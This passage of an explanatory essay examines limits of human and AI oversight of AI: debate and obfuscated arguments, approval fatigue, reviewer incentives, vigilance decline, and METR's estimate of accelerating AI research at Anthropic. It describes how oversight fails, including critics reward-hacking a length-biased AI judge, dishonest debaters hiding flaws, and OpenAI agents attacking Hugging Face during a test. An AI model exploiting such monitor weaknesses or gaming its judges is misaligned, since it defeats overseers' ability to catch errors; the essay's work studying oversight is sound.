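Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether using a reviewer from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the overlap was about the same within one company as between companies.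 Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. Even a human reviewer who is less accurate than the AI might help in the same way.

Review by a second model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by OpenAI's Codex, fixing 26 that had failed and breaking five that had worked. With the roles reversed, Codex fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13.

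### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can save a judge's time only if the honest side can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that honest debaters often failed to do this in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

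Their simplest illustration involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the number has no prime factors can pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, which is extremely hard. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest side's proof must contain an error somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

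Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would make a real debate fail, because a judge might see that factoring is the harder problem. But they thought a dishonest debater could build an argument like it for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no obvious way to tell such arguments from honest ones. Task splitting has the same weakness, because a wrong conclusion can rest on thousands of pieces that nearly all pass inspection. For the 10,000-line change, a ten-minute debate would fail if the code contained a flaw that neither model could find.

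Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with a new set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability and does not have to find a false one. Alice must then pick a probability she considers too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she cannot find it, she cannot show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and he wins. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

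However, Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 90% chance. If each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. People can rarely estimate probabilities that precisely, so the rules reject arguments that depend on such small differences, correct or not. To win, Alice needs a more robust argument, such as one based on several overlapping tests of the same piece of code. After correcting an error in an earlier version of the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that she can win with such an argument.

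The new rules reduce the risk that a judge approves something false, but they may also reject much sound work. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments are often long and fragile too, with many steps, any of which could invalidate the conclusion if wrong. The share of useful work the rules would accept depends on how often AI can find robust arguments for it, which the theory does not establish.

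Experiments in which a weaker AI model stands in for the human judge show other difficulties. In early trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics learned to win with long-winded answers because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers stopped this by restricting what critics could write. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

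## The case that design and incentives are at fault, not human capacity

Advocates of pacing and advocates of scalable oversight both assume that people cannot keep up with AI. A third group of researchers thinks people could oversee far more than they do. In their view, companies and governments give overseers a badly designed job, reward them for something other than oversight, and blame them when things go wrong.

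This argument is older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, describes designers who see the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operator gets the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over from automatic controls needs more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched the controls for months may overcorrect and set the process swinging, and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the correction. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get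 a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time to prepare.

Watching for faults is hardly easier. People can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so Bainbridge thought an automatic alarm had to do it, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log is little help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging the computer's decisions.

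Programmers who supervise coding agents are in a similar position. The agent does the routine work that used to keep them in practice and leaves them the bugs it can't fix, in code they didn't write.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, instead of compensating for a fault until it is beyond control. If a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. If no automatic response to them is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the company should not build the plant.

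These remedies cost money or reduce speed, and the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge did not deny that people have limits. The half-hour figure came from research published in 1950, so designers in the 1980s could have known about it and planned the job around it.

### Agents and their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent are trying to get a job done while also judging whether each of its actions is safe. The agent asks for permission so often that they stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. It also produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and the interface shows whatever is easy to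 display.

Training could make this worse. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later models learn to write more such summaries, and people check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it.

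They propose many ways to support overseers. For big decisions, the software could make people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. It could also group related actions so that people have fewer approvals to give. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also drop output targets that punish careful review, and make sure that nobody approves work they personally benefit from. To check whether people are still paying attention, employers could plant known errors or look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

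Most of these ideas come from older research on automation, and the paper doesn't test them together on agents. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI. If that holds for agents, a developer who builds in more checks may lose customers to one who doesn't.

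In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that overseers need to know what a system can do, observe what it is doing, control how it works and intervene in time. Developers mostly provide tools for intervening, which are of little use to someone who can't tell when to intervene. They do this because a pause button or an approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

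Agents can leave very long records of simple tasks. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Checking only the answer can be just as inadequate. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. By luck, the result was close enough to pass, and the team discovered the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

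A researcher had a much quicker way to check another task, in which the agent had to tell when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple plot of their positions shows at a glance whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. Passi and Singh want developers to provide more cues like this, chosen for the task and the user's expertise. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if the agent mixes up programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

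Passi and Singh also advise developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts. Organisations that deploy agents should secure access to logs and the right to independent review before adopting a system. They should give overseers paid time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and add checks by teams and by the organisation as a whole.

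### Responsibility without control

Governments often allow an algorithm to be used only if a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these approaches required. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often overruled algorithms that assess defendants, but typically for the worse, by detaining people the algorithm had recommended for release.

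Green also objects that such rules make a bad algorithm look safe and shift blame for its errors to junior staff. Police in Detroit, for example, arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors and the vendors were responsible for deploying such a system.

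Elish (2019) calls people in the officers' position "moral crumple zones". They take the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Passi and Singh think users of AI agents risk becoming moral crumple zones too. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". That is reassuring if the controls work, but it also suggests that users are responsible if the controls fail.

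Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show in writing that it suits the decision, and provide evidence from experiments that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. If the people in the experiments failed to catch errors, the agency would have to change the system or abandon it, and could not just assign an employee to oversee it.

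But Green is not confident that better design can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, but doesn't eliminate it. Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Checking is easier than producing for other kinds of work, such as a sudoku, where the finished grid contains everything needed to check it. A score for a defendant's risk of reoffending lacks that information, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever find out whether the score was right. Gaube and colleagues likewise blame poor design for giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but accept that some oversight may not be humanly possible.

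### Paying people to check

People who can find errors still need a reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI makes it more expensive to keep people checking. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a check costs the reviewer effort worth c, the AI fails with probability p, and a check finds a failure with probability d. If the company pays a reward r for each failure caught, checking is worth the reviewer's effort only if the expected reward covers it:

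p × d × r ≥ c, so r ≥ c / (p × d)

In the imaginary company described earlier, a reviewer spends 24 minutes on each code change. If that effort is worth $20 and a check catches 80% of failures, the reward for each failure caught must be at least $250 to offset the effort when 10% of changes are faulty, and at least $2,500 when only 1% are.

The company's total bill doesn't have to rise, since it pays ten times as much per caught failure but a tenth as often. For a reviewer who checks 20 changes a day, the rewards average $400 a day in both cases. But the company gets a tenth as many caught failures for its money, and the reviewer waits longer for each reward. The average wait is about six working days at a failure rate of 1% and about three months at 0.1%, and many people would lose interest long before three months had passed.

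The cost does rise steeply if the company can see only whether the final result was right, because it then has to reward every correct result, including those the AI got right without help. A check improves the chance of a correct result by only p × d, so the minimum reward is the same as before, but the company now pays it for nearly every change. With a 1% failure rate, 20 changes a day would cost almost $50,000.

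Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. The payment may grow more slowly under more elaborate schemes, but if they reward accuracy alone, it still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the company can't fine them. Real reviewers may also care about their reputation or the people an error would hurt, though according to Wharton's article, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

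Yin and colleagues offer a remedy too. The company deliberately plants errors in a share ρ of the AI's work and pays a bonus b for each one that a reviewer corrects. As long as reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, they have a reason to check everything:

b ≥ c / (ρ × d)

The formula no longer includes the AI's own failure rate. If the company plants an error in one change out of 20, a $500 bonus is enough, however reliable the AI becomes.

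The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure they never go live. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. If the AI's own failure rate is 1%, about five out of six faulty changes a reviewer sees will be planted, so reviewers may get good at spotting the company's tests instead of the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, though a little distrust may be healthy for a reviewer of AI code.

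Wharton's article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 1% of the imaginary company's 1,000 daily changes are faulty, and all the faulty ones fall within a known group of 100. The failure rate in that group is 10%, so the reward drops back to $250, and the ten reviewers have time to check every change in it. This would solve both the motivation and volume problems, but the article points out that modern AI tools tend to fail unpredictably.

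### Companies in a race

Companies face a similar calculation. If the AI fails once in 10,000 changes, a $20 check on each change that catches 80% of failures pays for itself only when a failure would cost the company at least $250,000. If a failure does $1 million of damage but the company bears only a tenth of it, the company saves money by skipping the check, even though the check would prevent $80 of damage on average, four times its cost. Competition also discourages checking, because rivals can get ahead in the time it takes.

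Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies in such a race should not be allowed to regulate themselves. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried about AI, but points out that the worry did not stop Anthropic from preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them once they became inconvenient.

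Karpf also worries about how embedded evaluators would be paid. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who sit beside its staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Ramos's *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* also objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide how much risk society should accept.

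METR criticized Anthropic's public risk report after spending 11 weeks inside the company, which is some evidence against Karpf's prediction. But an evaluator who stays for years may find it harder to remain independent.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the law that Amodei outlined in November would let the government block a model's training or use inside the company as well as its release. Hot Air objects that the outside auditors would come from a small circle with close ties to Anthropic. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. In the example above, a company that had to pay for all the damage would have good reason to make the $20 check.

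### What better design would cure

Better design would probably prevent many of the failures described here without requiring people to become more attentive or intelligent. Reviewers who approve too quickly because they have to meet an output target need a different target. Overseers who see a problem but can't stop the agent need more authority. Fewer permission prompts should reduce approval fatigue. The Detroit arrest might not have happened if the police department had tested how officers used the system before adopting it.

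Other failures would be harder to remove. The fly plot worked because a scientist knew what a walking fly should look like, and it still couldn't reveal labels that were off by one frame. Designers can provide quick cues for mistakes they expect, but someone has to discover the unexpected ones first, often by reading long records. Better displays can't supply expertise that an overseer lacks. Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools necessary but insufficient, partly because explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much.

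Some remedies even reduce the amount of work people can check. If the ten reviewers spend a fifth of their time on breaks, training and practice without AI, they can read 160 changes a day instead of 200. If one in 20 of those is a planted test, only 152 are real work. The reviewers may check those changes much better, but more than 800 others go unread.

Screening can cover far more, as when OpenAI's AI reviewer reduced 720 possible interruptions to three questions for a person. This is good design, but it is also scalable oversight, and it depends on how often the AI reviewer is wrong. A one-off improvement also helps for only a limited time. If redesign let reviewers cover ten times as much work and AI output doubled every year, the growth would cancel the gain in a little over three years. If output grew 62% a month, as the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI did in October, that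 would take less than five months, though growth that fast is unlikely to last.

Supporters of the design view can reply that the volume of work is a choice. The imaginary company doesn't have to let agents propose 1,000 changes a day when its staff can read only 200. Under Bainbridge's rule that a computer should work at a speed its overseer can follow, the company would cut the number to 200 or hire more reviewers. This is pacing applied within a single company. But if Karpf is right about companies in a race, few will adopt it unless their rivals have to do the same.

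## The case that human slowness also holds AI development back

AI companies also need people to choose experiments, judge results and approve spending, and hospitals, banks and ministries have to decide whether to use the product. A fourth group of researchers argues that the slowness of these people and institutions limits how fast AI can advance and spread. If they are right, society has time to adapt even if nobody orders a slowdown.

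### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A technology can be normal in their sense and still transform society, as electricity and the internet did over decades and through people's decisions about how to use them. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that will soon escape human control.

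Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, getting people to use the product and reorganising work around it. The reorganising usually takes longest. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

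They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They count audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs as control, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. They think companies have a commercial reason to invest in control, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor later described a case in which their view would not apply. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with people who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed a strong enough form of general AI in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen.

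Although Anthropic expects very fast progress, it accepts part of the argument. It wrote in June that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner. It concluded that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people.

But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with adoption. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in its first weeks of use on important software, and fixing them is now the slow part of the job. An attacker with a similar model doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures or a legislature to write rules. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was involved.

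### Amdahl's law

Inside AI companies, the argument rests on a formula from computer science called Amdahl's law, which describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose people do a share h of the work on a project, AI speeds up the rest s times, and the steps follow one another. If the project used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes h and the rest now takes (1 − h)/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

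total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the AI becomes, the human part still takes h, so the total speed-up can never exceed 1/h.

A 100-day project might include 20 days of human decisions and checks. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the AI were instantaneous, the 20 human days would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 5 times. If people do only 5 days of the work, the same AI cuts the project to 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days, a speed-up of about 6.9 times, and the maximum rises to 20 times.

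This arithmetic can give companies an uncomfortable incentive to drop human checks on AI. Once the project is down to 28 days, faster AI can save at most eight more, while handing 15 of the 20 human days to AI saves 13.5. If people spent those 15 days checking the AI's work, replacing them would save more time than any further increase in the AI's speed. When agents have to wait for a person's approval, the delay is easy to see, and a company that keeps the check may fall behind one that doesn't.

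Skipping the checks would save only another day and a half, so a company in a hurry gains much more from replacing its human reviewers with AI than from then dropping review. The danger therefore depends largely on how much the AI reviewers miss. Anthropic has already moved in this direction. After human code review became a bottleneck, it had an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it was merged. Anthropic later estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool would have added something to human review, but about two thirds would still have got through.

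Companies don't always gain a competitive advantage by cutting back on checks. Uber and General Motors both gave up developing driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about commercial incentives. But road accidents are public and somebody investigates them, whereas a flawed experiment inside an AI company may go unnoticed for months, and the company can use the resulting model in the meantime.

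### Limits that would remain without people

Some limits on AI research have nothing to do with slow humans. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks what would happen once AI did all the research. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved little more than one. Some steps also have to wait for others. If each of ten experiments depends on the result of the one before and takes a week, the series lasts ten weeks, whether ten agents are available or a million. Useful research effort is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

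effective research = min(research inputs, capacity to divide and combine the work)

The inputs to AI development include both researchers and computing power. AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

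If the capacity to divide the work grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress could explode as standard models predict. If that capacity grows somewhat more slowly, the explosion would be more gradual. If it grows more slowly still, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion is still likely, but he also thinks hardly anyone has studied how quickly this capacity grows.

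Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, so clever software alone would not set off an intelligence explosion. In a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

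Overseers can count on a shortage of chips for extra time more than on a shortage of reviewers. A company can remove a human bottleneck by dropping the human check, but that doesn't shorten a week-long experiment.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of whether such limits are holding development back. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

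METR's main published estimate is that growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

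That range makes a great difference to overseers. In the hypothetical year when oversight ran at 1.3 times its old speed, capability research ran at twice its old speed and added 8.4 months of lag. If capability research had run at 1.4 times its old speed, it would have added only 1.2 months. At 1.1 times, overseers would have gained 2.4 months.

Two separate arguments support a figure of 1.4. METR gets it by including models from all developers, and suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gets it from Anthropic's scores alone. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and Ord treats the resulting jump in its scores as a one-off. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly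 on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted.

Outsiders can't settle that argument. The redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of several possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

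Anthropic's reports have also moved towards METR's estimate. The company had set a warning line at two years of progress in one year, and said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the line.

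METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that computing power at Anthropic did not grow faster than before, yet progress roughly doubled because AI added so much research labour. This counts against strong claims that computing power is the binding constraint, because the extra labour would then have made little difference. Davidson thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which is compatible with a milder version of Erdil's argument. But even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and doesn't believe society could cope with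 that.

The finding reveals less about slow people. METR's published list of possible bottlenecks covers algorithms, computing power and data, but not the time people need to review work and make decisions. Figures from Anthropic's staff hint that something is holding the research back. Those who used its best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. Yet overall progress only doubled. If AI speeds up part of the work 12 times and the whole only twice, Amdahl's law gives the share that AI has not sped up:

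h = (1/2 − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 45%

On these numbers, the total speed-up could not exceed 2.2 times until AI took over some of that 45%. The formula can't show whether people or experiments cause the delay.

The figure of 12 is also doubtful, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The paper describes this as very unlikely.

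Another estimate starts from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that such an increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. If the true gain were fourfold, the share of work that AI had not sped up would fall from 45% to a third. If it were only twofold, nothing would be holding the research back. The case for a human bottleneck at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on how far its employees overestimate their productivity.

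### The shrinking human share

Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only if h stays the same, and h is probably falling at Anthropic. The company's index of research automation shows Claude leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI did at least large chunks under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

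Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Claude did much of the rating, so it was partly rating its own contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how long anyone waits. A task that Claude leads can still wait a day for its supervisor to look at it.

People's role is increasingly to choose the goals and judge the results, and it is unclear how long they will be better at this than AI. Anthropic's June paper describes a test on 129 moments when a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. The share of proposals it rated better rose from 51% for the best model of November 2025 to 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But where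 the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from such trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is a lot to conclude from a short record at one company. Naam finds that the length of ordinary internal research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said METR's report had proved him seriously wrong.

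### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about how research works. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society often misunderstood each other because they had different models of automation in mind.

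Some pictured an explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research, each advance speeds up the next, and people eventually play almost no part. Others expected a fizzle, in which AI still automates the research but the research yields too little to keep progress accelerating. The report adapts two more models from Kapoor. In the Amdahl's law model, AI never masters certain tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes, and those tasks keep the pace of progress manageable. In the "expanding pie" model, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

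Both camps can fit awkward evidence into their models. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a basic limit, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that would soon improve. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, and those who expect slow progress see the easy tasks running out. METR's estimate is open to the same dispute because it covers well-specified tasks and leaves out much of the messy work where people might still be slowest.

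Toner and colleagues suggest some signs to watch for. If researchers keep having to take on new tasks that AI can't do, that would support the expanding pie view. How quickly AI moves from writing code to running experiments, and then to proposing ideas and setting strategy, would help show how soon full automation might come. Much of this information exists only inside AI companies.

The expanding pie model offers overseers limited reassurance. People would stay central to the research, but it might still move very fast, and they might be needed for work other than checking it. Under Amdahl's law, the pace stays manageable only as long as companies leave people in the slow steps.

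Automated AI research might also take time to affect other fields. An AI system that excels at AI research may need new data, or slow trial and error, before it is good at medicine or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues think such a lag could give governments time to respond. But they also warn that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Governments that found out only then would have lost most of their time to respond.

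## How reliably people catch rare errors in automated work

The effect of replacing a human check with an automated one depends on how many errors the human check was catching. If trained, attentive people reliably spot rare errors in long runs of good work, then the main limits on human oversight are time and staffing. Psychologists have studied this question since the Second World War. Much of the best recent evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where cancers are also rare and missed ones often come to light later.

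### Long watches and rare targets

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer that moved one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 moves, and they had to report each skip. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Even highly motivated people could not concentrate for that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

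Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of experiments. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well but want more evidence before they report it. Early experiments supported both explanations. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from either of the other two.

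An overseer of AI usually has an easier job than a radar operator, because a log or a code change stays on the screen, but people miss rare things even in pictures they can study for as long as they like. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with a search task similar to checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports this result.

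*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who rarely find what they're searching for look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Professional experience doesn't prevent this, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

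### Ten failures in 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer looks at all of them, detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

failures caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The reviewer has done well by most standards, yet fewer than 2% of the flags point to actual failures. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs about 85 hours to find nine failures.

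If detection falls to 60%, because the reviewer is tired or has stopped expecting to find anything, the reviewer catches six failures and misses four instead of one. The total number of flags only drops from about 509 to 506, so a manager who only counts flags won't notice. If the reviewer also starts wanting more evidence before flagging anything, the false alarm rate might fall from 5% to 1%. One flag in 18 would then be real, compared with one in 57 before, so the reviewer could seem to have improved even though four times as many failures get through.

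False alarms also lead people to distrust real ones. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite findings that between 85% and 99% of hospital alarms are invalid and that nurses respond more slowly to real ones as a result. They also cite a finding that computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with two thirds of them, though these figures come from a company that sells security software.

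### When the machine has already answered

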